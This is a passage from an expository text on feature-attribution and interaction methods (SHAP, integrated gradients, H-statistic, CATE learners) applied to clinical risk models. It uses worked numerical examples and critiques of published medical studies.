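A score that describes the model should at least help us predict how the model will respond when a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear don't guarantee this. This large class includes SHAP and integrated gradients. As before, *complete* means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. *Linear* means that when a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its curve would get alone.

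Suppose two models predict risk from lactate alone. Both predict 0.40 for a patient whose lactate is 4, and both have an average prediction of 0.10. Completeness requires lactate's score to be the difference, 0.30, in both models. But near a lactate of 4, the first model's prediction may rise with lactate while the second's falls, so the positive score doesn't show whether a higher lactate would raise or lower the prediction. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, since each feature's curve in an additive model can be treated the same way.

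The general proof shows that any score is compatible with any behavior near the patient. One can always change the model far away from the patient until the average, and with it the score, takes the desired value. Now suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviors, such as rising and falling, from the scores. Call the probability of recognizing a rising model the sensitivity and the probability of recognizing a falling one the specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all models,

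sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also achieves 1. The result holds for any patient and any feature if the baseline data include values outside the range of interest and the type of model is flexible enough. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear regression isn't.

This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave like the counterexamples. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. They used the scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they measure how the model behaves near the example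 being explained. Every method performed close to random guessing on images.

A more direct approach is to change the feature and run the model again. To find out how the predicted risk depends on a patient's lactate, an analyst can enter several lactate values and leave the rest of the record unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. Suppose we want to detect whether the output changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

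1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features, which is often still feasible for a computer. The result still describes only the model, and changing one feature by itself can create an impossible patient, which is also a problem for marginal SHAP.

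### Tests on clinical data

In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) compared scoring methods on 43,005 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital. They trained five deep networks to predict death in the hospital from 164 features, most of them recorded hourly over the first 24 hours. The networks' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 10% of values with their feature's average, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. They repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on.

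The table shows roughly the average accuracy over all these steps for four of the networks. Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes. A lower number means accuracy fell faster, which Meng and colleagues take as a sign of better importance scores.

| Scoring method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
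| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Permutation (change in output) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.655 | 0.677 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Ablation (replacing one value at a time) | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

Sampled Shapley values and permutation were no better than a random order. Integrated gradients did well on IMV-LSTM but barely beat the random order on TCN, so a method that works on one network may not work on another. The best method, ArchDetect, enters one value into an otherwise all-zero record and measures how much the output changes. Its lead may be partly due to its baseline of zeros, because most of the other methods that needed a baseline used random values. The comparison is also a deletion test, so a method could do well by giving high scores to suppressors.

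Meng and colleagues then used ArchDetect to list the 50 most important features for each network. Any two lists had at least 40 features in common. They consider this agreement necessary for the scores to be correct, reasoning that there is only one true set of important features. But lactate was on the list for the most accurate network and on none of the other four. Meng and colleagues conclude that the weaker networks underestimated lactate's importance. Those networks may also have obtained the same information from other features, in which case lactate's absence from their lists would be correct.

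Different methods can also disagree about the same model, as SHAP, LIME and permutation importance did in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. That study used 353,680 records, so the disagreement is probably not due to a small sample.

Different importance methods sometimes agree. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME both ranked the heart's pumping capacity first, diabetes second and age third. The study concludes that these are "indisputably the core predictors". The agreement is reassuring about the model, but both methods assign importance to suppressors, which improve predictions without being related to the outcome themselves, so they could agree on one. The medical evidence linking all three features to heart failure is a much better reason to believe they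 matter.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Scores can change even when the method and the data stay the same. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, built on Framingham heart study data. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure had the two highest SHAP rankings in one model but were at the bottom in some of the others.

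Many models can predict about equally well but suggest different explanations, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models* found that models predicting death in intensive care performed comparably with different sets of features, but a feature's share of importance and its rank depended on which other features were in the set. The balance of the training data can also affect which features rank highest. *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data* trained lung-cancer models on British primary-care records with varying proportions of cancer cases. As cases became rarer, LIME's top ten features overlapped less and less with those of a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without cancer.

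Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable when features are strongly correlated. Suppose systolic and diastolic pressure carry nearly the same information, and one good model relies more on systolic pressure while another relies more on diastolic. A single ranking that puts either feature first misdescribes one of the models, so the only ranking that doesn't contradict either model leaves the two features tied.

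When two features are correlated, chance often determines which one a model relies on more. In boosted decision trees, later trees fit what earlier trees leave unexplained, so whichever feature the first tree happens to select leaves less for the other to explain. In neural networks, the random starting weights can have a similar effect. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset, pairs of retrained models ranked two correlated features in opposite orders 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

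Variables can matter even when models disagree about their importance. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) discusses a study in which five algorithms predicted people's sex from the same brain scans with 86% to 90% accuracy but relied on different brain regions. The researchers took this as evidence against consistent differences between male and female brains. Del Giudice replies that algorithms often select different features from a correlated set, even when the underlying pattern is stable. We can therefore infer little about the brain from the disagreement either way.

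Researchers can at least measure the instability. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, recommend resampling the data and reporting a confidence interval for each patient's SHAP values, particularly in cancer research, where many outcomes are rare. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced the flip rate below 1% in their tests. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues for averaging the models before explaining the combined model. The two procedures can give different results because importance measures are nonlinear.

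Neither procedure removes suppressors. In the blood-pressure example, every accurate model has to correct for age, so age would keep its high score no matter how many models an analyst averaged.

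## Can importance or interaction scores show moderation?

Importance and interaction scores would not show whether one feature moderates the effect of another even if an analyst avoided every problem described so far, with independent features, no suppressors, a perfectly accurate model and exact SHAP values. Two very small models are enough to prove this.

### Two models with the same scores

Let T be a treatment and B a biomarker. Each equals +1 if present and −1 if absent, both values are equally likely, and T and B are independent. Two models predict a patient's probability of recovery:

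model one = 0.5 + 0.2T + 0.2B

model two = 0.5 + 0.4TB

| Patient | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, has the biomarker | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Treated, lacks the biomarker | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Untreated, has the biomarker | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Untreated, lacks the biomarker | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In model one, treatment adds 0.4 to the probability for everyone. In model two, it adds 0.8 for patients with the biomarker and subtracts 0.8 for patients without it. The biomarker moderates the effect of treatment only in model two.

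For a treated patient with the biomarker, both models predict 0.9. Both have an average prediction of 0.5, so SHAP divides the 0.4 difference between T and B. In model one, revealing T raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.7, and then revealing B raises it to 0.9. The opposite order gives the same amounts, so each feature gets 0.2. In model two, revealing T first changes nothing, because half of the treated patients have a prediction of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The same is true of B, so whichever feature is revealed second gets the whole 0.4. Averaged over the two orders, each feature again gets 0.2.

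The two waterfall plots are therefore identical. Any rule for recognizing moderation from such a plot would give the same answer for both models, so it would be wrong about one.

The global rankings match as well. In both models, every patient has a SHAP value of either +0.2 or −0.2 for each feature, so T and B tie with a mean absolute value of 0.2. Permutation importance differs between the models. If the predicted probabilities are correct, shuffling T raises the average squared error by 0.08 in model one and by 0.32 in model two. But T and B still tie within each model, and the larger increase shows only that model two relies more on T, not that the effect of T reverses.

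Model two is a simple case of a general result. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, SHAP divides the output equally among them, whatever their values. If two such features have values of 1 and 10, their product is 10 and each gets a score of 5.

*The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) explains the equal split with the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory. A group's dividend is the part of its joint contribution that no smaller group within it accounts for. A feature's SHAP value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every larger group it belongs to. For our patient, the dividends in model one are 0.2 for T alone, 0.2 for B alone and 0 for the pair. In model two they are 0, 0 and 0.4. T and B therefore each score 0.2 in both models, although the score is the feature's own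 contribution in model one and half of a joint contribution in model two.

### What a plot of all patients reveals

Individual patients' SHAP values contain more information than their average. In model one, T's value is +0.2 for every treated patient. In model two, it is +0.2 for treated patients with the biomarker and −0.2 for treated patients without it. A dependence plot for T would have a single point above "treated" for model one and two separate points for model two. Coloring model two's plot by B would show that one of these points contains only patients with the biomarker and the other only patients without it.

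Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found such a pattern in a model of 20-year mortality trained on 14,407 people in a US health survey. Many participants had a systolic blood pressure of 180, but its SHAP value varied widely among them. Coloring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more in younger people.

With only two features, the vertical spread in T's values can only come from B. With 50 features, it could come from any of the other 49 or from several together, so the analyst has to color the plot by one feature after another. A global ranking does not show the pattern.

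### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values separate a feature's own contribution from the contributions it makes jointly with others. They start from a difference of differences. For features i and j and a set S of other known features, it is

∇(S) = v(S, i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

where v is again the expected prediction when only the listed features are known. The formula gives how much more i adds when j is known than when it isn't. The next step averages ∇ over all sets S, and then each feature in the pair receives half. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, the interaction value for M features is

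Φᵢⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 2)! / (2 × (M − 1)!) ] × ∇(S)

A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values. With two features, S can only be empty and the fraction is one half. For the patient with both T and B:

- In model one, ∇ = 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0. The interaction value is 0, and each feature keeps a main effect of 0.2.
- In model two, ∇ = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4. Each feature gets an interaction value of 0.2 and a main effect of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

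This fixes the failure for these two models, but the total interaction of 0.4 is measured from the average prediction, so it differs from the effect of treating this patient, which is 0.8. To get that effect, the analyst has to subtract the total interaction of −0.4 for an untreated patient who also has the biomarker.

In the mortality model, Lundberg and colleagues used interaction values to plot how the difference in risk between men and women changed with age, and found that it was largest at about 60. Ordinary SHAP values did not show this clearly, because being male raised the predicted risk at every age. In a second model, which predicted kidney failure in 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. Lundberg and colleagues cite earlier research on heart disease in men and on inflammation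 to argue that both patterns are plausible.

SHAP interaction values take a lot of computation for most models. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute ordinary SHAP values for the kidney data and more than three years for the interaction values. For tree models, analysts can save time by running the fast SHAP algorithm once with feature j fixed as known and once with it fixed as unknown. The difference gives j's interactions with every other feature. Deep networks have no equally fast exact method, so analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of feature sets.

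### Interactions among three or more features

Pairwise scores can mislead when three features act together. For example, if a third feature, C, has the same coding as T and B, the model 0.5 + 0.4TBC has no main effects or two-feature terms, because the expected prediction stays at 0.5 until all three features are known. For a patient with all three, SHAP gives each feature 0.133. The SHAP interaction values are a total of 0.2 for each of the three pairs and a main effect of −0.067 for each feature. These values add up to 0.4, but they split the model's single three-way interaction into nine nonzero entries, two for each pair and one for each feature.

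Higher-order indices also score larger groups. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld describe the Shapley–Taylor index, for which the analyst chooses a maximum group size k. Groups smaller than k receive exactly their own dividend, and the dividend of any group larger than k is divided equally among the groups of size k inside it. For the three-feature model, k = 2 gives each pair 0.133 and each single feature 0, while k = 3 gives the triple the whole 0.4 and everything else 0. A three-way interaction can therefore appear as such only if the analyst sets k to at least 3.

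Software for such indices is available. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) introduced an algorithm that computes Shapley interactions of any order for tree models, and *shapiq* (2024) is a package that estimates them for other models and draws them as a network. It is less clear whether people can use the output, and *Beyond TreeSHAP* calls for user studies to test whether higher-order explanations improve users' understanding of a model.

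### Other ways to find an interaction

*Integrated Hessians* extends integrated gradients to pairs of features. It uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one feature changes as another feature changes. A second derivative is 0 if the two features don't interact. The score for two different features is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The baseline is 0 for both T and B. In model one, the second derivative is 0, so the score is 0. In model two, the second derivative is 0.4 and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so the score is 0.1 in each direction. Integrated gradients gives T a total of 0.2, which leaves 0.1 as T's main effect, although model two has no main effects. The method detects the interaction but assigns half of it to single features.

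Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld note that gradient-based methods rely on mathematical properties that a model may lack. Many networks consist of units of the form max(0, z), whose second derivative is 0 everywhere except at z = 0. Analysts replace these units with smooth curves before applying Integrated Hessians, so they explain a network slightly different from the original.

*Detection from network weights* needs no patient records once the network is trained. Features can only begin to interact where a hidden unit combines them, so the method uses the weights entering each unit of the first hidden layer. For each unit, it multiplies the smaller of a pair's two absolute weights by a bound on how strongly the unit can influence the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over all units. This is fast, but it can give high scores to pairs that don't interact. For example, a network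 might compute max(0, T + B) − max(0, −T − B). Both units combine T and B with large weights, so the pair gets a high score, even though the output always equals T + B, which has no interaction.

*Friedman's H-statistic* compares the partial dependence curves of two features with a joint surface, which shows the average prediction as both vary. Without an interaction, the joint surface for two features is the sum of their separate curves. After shifting each to average zero, the statistic is

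H² = Σ (joint − curve of T − curve of B)² / Σ joint²

H is 0 for model one. For model two, both separate curves are flat and the joint surface is 0.4TB, so H is 1. H would also be 1 for 0.5 + 0.004TB, where the interaction hardly matters, because H measures the interaction only as a share of the pair's joint effect. H also doesn't give the direction of the interaction.

*Individual what-if curves*, which statisticians call individual conditional expectation curves, are probably the easiest to read. The analyst changes T in one patient's record, keeps everything else fixed and plots the predictions, then repeats this for other patients. In model one, every line rises by 0.4. In model two, half the lines rise by 0.8 and half fall by 0.8, so their average, the partial dependence curve, is flat. If the lines aren't parallel, the model contains an interaction with T. As with dependence plots,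 finding the other feature takes further work, such as coloring the lines by B.

A search for interactions needs less computation if it calculates the difference of differences in only two situations. ArchDetect, which did best in the comparison of scoring methods on intensive-care data, was designed for this kind of search. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld describe its score as combining the squared interaction when all other features have the patient's values with the squared interaction when they are all at the baseline. Squaring keeps the two interactions from canceling out, but it also means the score doesn't show the direction of the interaction.

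### Correlated features

The examples so far used independent features. When features are correlated, an interaction score can be nonzero even for a model that uses only one of them. The earlier model predicts risk from creatinine and ignores eGFR, although each value determines the other. Under conditional SHAP, the expected risk is 0.10 with nothing known and 0.30 with either value or both known. The difference of differences is 0.30 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.20. This score reflects only the information the two features share, though a reader could mistake it for an interaction in which each feature weakens the other's effect.

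Marginal SHAP correctly gives 0 here, because eGFR alone leaves the expected risk at 0.10. As before, it calculates this by running the model on impossible patients. The H-statistic and what-if curves have the same problem. *shapiq* offers both marginal and conditional filling-in, so readers can't tell from the software's name which kind of interaction a paper reports.

Training can also produce a model with an interaction that does not exist in the patients. Suppose that risk rises with the square of systolic blood pressure and that diastolic pressure is always close to 60% of systolic. The product of the two pressures is then about 0.6 times the square of systolic pressure, so a model can fit the data almost equally well using the product. Such a model contains an interaction, and every method should find it, although the patients have only a curved effect of systolic pressure. Retraining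 may produce a network that uses the square instead, which removes the interaction with almost no change in accuracy.

### Interactions depend on the scale

Models of yes-or-no outcomes usually add contributions in log-odds, then convert the sum to a probability. Suppose a patient with neither of two risk factors has log-odds of −3 for a complication, and each factor adds 2.

| Risk factors present | Log-odds | Risk |
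|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| One | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | 1 | 0.73 |

In log-odds, each factor adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. In probability, the first factor adds 0.22 and the second adds another 0.46. The difference of differences is 0.73 − 0.27 − 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.24. Two analysts could compute interaction scores for the same model, one in log-odds and the other in probability, and correctly reach different conclusions about whether the factors interact.

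The choice of scale matters for treatment decisions. If the factors are causes and doctors could remove one, they would prevent 46 complications per 100 patients with both factors, but only 22 per 100 patients with just one. An interaction score of 0 in log-odds would not show this difference. However, log-odds always convert to probabilities between 0 and 1, and they match the regression coefficients that medical researchers already know.

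Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, chose log-odds for the second reason. Their score is the difference of differences between a patient's values and reference values, divided by the size of both changes:

score = [f(xⱼ, xₖ) − f(rⱼ, xₖ) − f(xⱼ, rₖ) + f(rⱼ, rₖ)] / [(xⱼ − rⱼ) × (xₖ − rₖ)]

Here f is the predicted log-odds, r marks a reference value, and all other features keep the patient's values. For a logistic regression with a product term, the score equals the coefficient of that term, but it would not if f were the predicted probability.

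Some interactions exist on every scale. In model two, treatment raises the probability of recovery for some patients and lowers it for others. No conversion that keeps probabilities in the same order can turn this reversal into a constant effect. A reversal is therefore stronger evidence of moderation than a change in the size of an effect. A paper that bases a claim of moderation on a change in size needs to state the scale.

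### Too many combinations and too few patients

Fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. If none of the pairs interacted and an analyst tested each at the usual 5% level, about 61 would appear significant by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs prevents most of these false alarms, but it lowers the threshold to about 0.00004, which makes real interactions harder to detect. Some readable models avoid part of the problem by allowing only a few pair terms.

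Interactions are hard to detect even one at a time. Suppose n patients divide equally among the four combinations of T and B, and the outcome has variance σ² within each combination. The estimated average effect of T has a variance of 4σ²/n. The estimated difference between its effects in the two biomarker groups has a variance of 16σ²/n, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the average effect. Detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. These multiples are larger if few patients have the biomarker.

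This limit also applies to deep networks. Shao and colleagues simulated 50,000 records with 100 features and 20 true pairwise interactions, and trained a network with ten hidden layers on 60% of them. It predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.95. The interaction scores had the correct sign for all 20 pairs and ranked them almost perfectly. But only the ten strongest interactions stood out. The other ten had scores close to 0, like those of pairs with no interaction. Some of the missed interactions were probably substantial, since their coefficients came from a range of −10 to 10, compared with −1 to 1 for the linear effects of single features. A score near 0 may therefore mean only that the network didn't learn the interaction, in which case no explanation method can recover it from the network.

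### Interactions in clinical studies

Medical papers have started to report interaction scores, though usually for tree models. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) studied 35,702 adults at three Japanese hospitals. They predicted death, reoperation, infection and other major complications within 30 days, which occurred in 10.9% of patients. The models used 36 features known before surgery and 7 recorded during surgery or in the next six hours. They tested models at each hospital after training them at the other two.

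They computed SHAP interaction values for up to 2,000 patients from each test hospital and averaged the absolute values. For both kinds of boosted trees, the length of the operation was at the center of the resulting map and interacted with fluid balance, albumin (a blood protein), age, a marker of inflammation and the type of surgery. The absolute values don't show whether, for example, low albumin makes a long operation more dangerous or less. The map also displays only the strongest fifth of the values, so it would show prominent interactions even if all of them were small.

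The accuracy figures suggest that the interactions may be small. A logistic regression on the same 43 features had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.817 and 0.813 for the two boosted-tree models. The nonlinear effects and interactions in the tree models therefore improved AUROC by at most 0.007, though an interaction could still matter for a small group of patients. Nishino and colleagues did not formally test any interaction, and they pooled the scores from the three hospitals. Comparing the hospitals could have shown whether the same pairs of features interacted in each. They warn against reading the values as causal effects.

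Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of multiple machine learning models*, went further in interpreting an interaction, with weaker evidence. They studied 1,650 stroke patients at one hospital and predicted which of them could not walk without physical help. In their five-feature random forest, a high ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) had a larger SHAP value in men than in women. They call this a clinically important synergy and suggest that sex hormones may explain it. But the forest's AUROC fell from 0.868 on the training data to 0.681 on the test data, which they attribute partly to overfitting. A logistic regression reached 0.675 on the same test patients. If most of the forest's apparent advantage was memorized noise, its interactions may be noise too. Qiu and colleagues say the interactions need validation in independent patients.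 An easy preliminary check would have been to add a product term for sex and the cell ratio to their logistic regression.

*Investigating the Differential Impact of Psychosocial Factors by Patient Characteristics and Demographics* (Levy, Dimambro and colleagues, 2024), a study of suicide among US veterans, did include such a check. It compared 2,842 veterans who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018 with 14,042 living controls. Up to five controls were matched to each case by treatment facility, period and risk percentile from the Department of Veterans Affairs' existing prediction model. The features were 66 patient characteristics and 516 measures of the language in clinical notes from the last 30 days, such as the frequency of words for failure or fear.

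Researchers trained boosted trees separately for high-, moderate- and low-risk veterans and ranked the pairs of features by SHAP interaction value. For each of the top 1,000 pairs, they fitted a logistic regression with the two features and their product, and counted the interaction as validated if the product's p-value was below 0.05/1,000. When training gave patient characteristics at least some priority, validated pairs were concentrated among the top 100, with odds ratios from 2.9 to 11.5. The SHAP ranking was therefore informative about which products would be significant.

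"Validated" here means that a simpler model found the same interaction in the same group of veterans. Even that finding is less certain than the strict threshold suggests. The analysis treated each note as a separate unit, and the high-risk group had about 40 notes per patient. Notes about the same person resemble each other, so a regression that treats them as independent produces p-values that are too small. The threshold also corrects for only 1,000 tests, although the trees had already selected from the roughly 169,000 possible pairs of the 582 features.

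Adding the interactions to a regression raised its AUROC in high-risk veterans from 0.645 to 0.707 with the best of seven settings. This group's test set had only about 39 suicides, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.56 to 0.73 and 0.62 to 0.78). In moderate-risk veterans, the best setting raised the AUROC from 0.615 to 0.622, and most settings made the predictions slightly worse. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect interactions and that the findings may not apply outside this population.

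One of their examples also shows how easily an interaction can be misread. According to the text, negative language in the notes raises suicide risk more in patients with bipolar disorder. In the table of estimates, however, negative language goes with a higher risk in patients without the disorder and a slightly lower risk in those with it.

Shao and colleagues provide the main example with a deep network. They used records of 500,000 Black and white veterans aged 65 or older, of whom 88,027 received a dementia diagnosis within ten years. A network with eight hidden layers and 29 features had an AUROC of 0.74. The features that interacted most strongly with race were age (0.69) and body-mass index (−0.53). Age was scaled from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest, so a score of 0.69 means that the odds ratio between the oldest and youngest was roughly twice as large for Black veterans as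 for white ones. Another method, which fits a regression with product terms to the network's predictions, gave the same directions but a stronger interaction for body-mass index (−0.68) than for age (0.41).

Shao and colleagues support their result by citing two earlier publications with results in the same direction. This is the closest any of these clinical studies comes to confirming an interaction in other data, but it compares the model's result with the literature rather than testing it again. Shao and colleagues also point out that retraining the networks on the same records would change the scores, by an amount they had not yet measured.

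A second dataset might not settle the question either. The original study excluded veterans who died within ten years without a dementia diagnosis. If the gap in survival between Black and white veterans widened with age, this rule would remove proportionally more dementia-free Black veterans from the oldest groups. Dementia would then appear to increase faster with age among Black veterans even if the true increase were the same. Another study with the same exclusion rule could reproduce the interaction without showing that race changes how age affects the risk of dementia.

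## Which patient characteristics change the effect of a treatment?

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know which patient characteristics change its effect. A model that predicts outcomes may capture these interactions, but its importance scores mix them with prognosis. A *prognostic* variable shifts the outcome with or without treatment, while a *moderator* changes the treatment's effect. Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, give age as a common prognostic variable and hormone receptor status in cancer patients as a moderator. Medical papers often call moderators "predictive" variables, which is confusing because prognostic variables also predict the outcome.

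Suppose that half of all patients are old, half carry a biomarker and half take a drug, all independently of one another.

| Patient | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, has the biomarker | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Old, lacks the biomarker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Young, has the biomarker | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Young, lacks the biomarker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

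In a model that correctly predicts death from age, the biomarker and the drug, age has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.15, while the other two have 0.025 each. Age is by far the best predictor of death, but it doesn't affect who benefits from the drug. If we instead compute SHAP values for the drug's reduction in risk, the biomarker has a value of 0.05 and age has a value of 0.

Moderation, like other interactions, depends on the scale. Among patients with the biomarker, the drug cuts the risk by a fifth in the old and by half in the young, so age would be a moderator if we measured the benefit as a ratio. *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference in risk, which translates directly into the number of patients who avoid an event.

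### Why choosing a treatment is a causal question

In *Precision psychiatry needs causal inference*, Bernstorff and Jefsen (2025) argue that choosing between treatments means comparing what would happen under each, whereas a prognosis forecasts what will happen. They are replying to some psychiatrists who have proposed prioritizing prediction over the search for causes because they expect accurate predictions for individuals to lead to individualized treatment.

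Their main examples concern electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) for depression. Randomized trials consistently show that ECT helps, but doctors give it to severely depressed patients, who also tend to have more symptoms afterwards. In ordinary records, ECT would therefore predict a bad outcome, as in the earlier example of insulin and kidney disease.

The second example is a study in which researchers used brain scans to predict which patients would improve after ECT, and suggested that the scans could guide treatment decisions. They trained their algorithms only on patients who received ECT. Patients also improve because of placebo effects or the natural course of the illness, so the scans may have identified people who would have recovered anyway. The same doubt applies to any model of "treatment response" built without untreated patients for comparison.

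Bernstorff and Jefsen accept that prediction can be enough when doctors already know what works but fail to find the patients who need it. Their example is type 2 diabetes, which often goes undertreated in psychiatric patients. Even then, the high-risk patients must also be ones who would benefit from treatment. In the table, old patients without the biomarker have a 50% risk of death but gain nothing from the drug.

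### The conditional average treatment effect

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and nobody can observe both. The *conditional average treatment effect* (CATE) is the average difference between them among patients with the same recorded characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

If Y = 1 means death, τ in the example is −0.10 for patients with the biomarker and 0 for the others. A moderator is a variable that τ depends on. Sechidis and colleagues point out that τ is an average for a subgroup, whose members may respond differently from one another, although many papers call it an "individualized" effect.

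Researchers can estimate the CATE from data under three conditions:

- *Consistency:* a treated patient's recorded outcome is Y(1) and an untreated patient's is Y(0). One patient's treatment also must not affect another patient's outcome.
- *No unmeasured confounding:* among patients with the same x, whether a patient receives treatment is unrelated to the two potential outcomes.
- *Positivity:* patients with any given x have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

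The CATE then equals μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), the average outcome of treated patients with characteristics x minus that of untreated patients with the same characteristics. Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou (2021), in *Shrinkage Bayesian Causal Forests for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Estimation*, note that full randomization guarantees the second and third conditions. In hospital records, analysts can check whether the treated and untreated groups overlap, but no test can rule out an unmeasured confounder.

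### How to estimate it

The *S-learner* trains a single outcome model with treatment as one of the features. It predicts each patient's outcome with the treatment feature set to 1 and again with it set to 0, then subtracts the second prediction from the first to estimate the treatment effect. Because the model is trained to predict outcomes, it may miss weak interactions with treatment if they hardly improve those predictions.

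The *T-learner* trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts their predictions. Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Variable importance measures for heterogeneous causal effects*, warn that the difference may be erratic even if the analyst keeps both models smooth. For example, if one model slightly overestimates how much age raises the risk and the other slightly underestimates it, age will look like a moderator. TARNet, a neural network, is a compromise between the S-learner and the T-learner. It uses the same first layers for all patients but separate output layers for the treated and the untreated.

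The *doubly robust learner*, or DR-learner, first builds a stand-in for each patient's unobservable treatment effect, called a pseudo-outcome:

ψ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + [(a − π(x)) / (π(x) × (1 − π(x)))] × (y − μₐ(x))

Here a is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, y is the observed outcome, and π(x) is the probability of treatment for a patient with characteristics x. The last term uses the patient's actual outcome to correct the models' prediction. Another model then predicts ψ from the patient's characteristics, and its predictions are the estimated CATEs.

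In a trial with equal groups, π is 0.5, so the fraction in brackets is 2 for treated patients and −2 for untreated ones. An old patient with the biomarker has a predicted risk of 0.40 with the drug and 0.50 without it. If this patient takes the drug and survives, ψ is −0.10 + 2 × (0 − 0.40) = −0.90. If the patient takes it and dies, ψ is 1.10. Both values are far from the true effect of −0.10, but 40% of such patients die on the drug, so the values average to −0.10.

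If the outcome model wrongly predicts a risk of 0.30 with the drug, the pseudo-outcomes average 0 among treated patients and −0.20 among untreated ones, which still gives −0.10 overall. The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the outcome models or the treatment probabilities are right. In a randomized trial, the researchers know the treatment probabilities.

A *causal forest* is a variant of the random forest whose trees split patients into groups that differ in treatment effect rather than in outcome. To limit overfitting, each tree uses some patients to choose the splits and others to estimate the effects. Caron and colleagues use a related Bayesian method that fits prognosis and moderation as separate functions. It restricts the moderation function more heavily, on the assumption that moderation follows simpler patterns, and reports variable importance for each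 function.

### Importance scores for the estimated effect

Once a model estimates the treatment effect τ(x), an analyst can apply SHAP or integrated gradients to that estimate instead of the predicted outcome. The scores then measure how much each variable contributes to the estimated effect, but they can still be high for the wrong variables. *Overview and practical recommendations on using Shapley Values for identifying predictive biomarkers* (2025) describes the overlap between treatment-effect modeling and explanation methods as largely unexplored.

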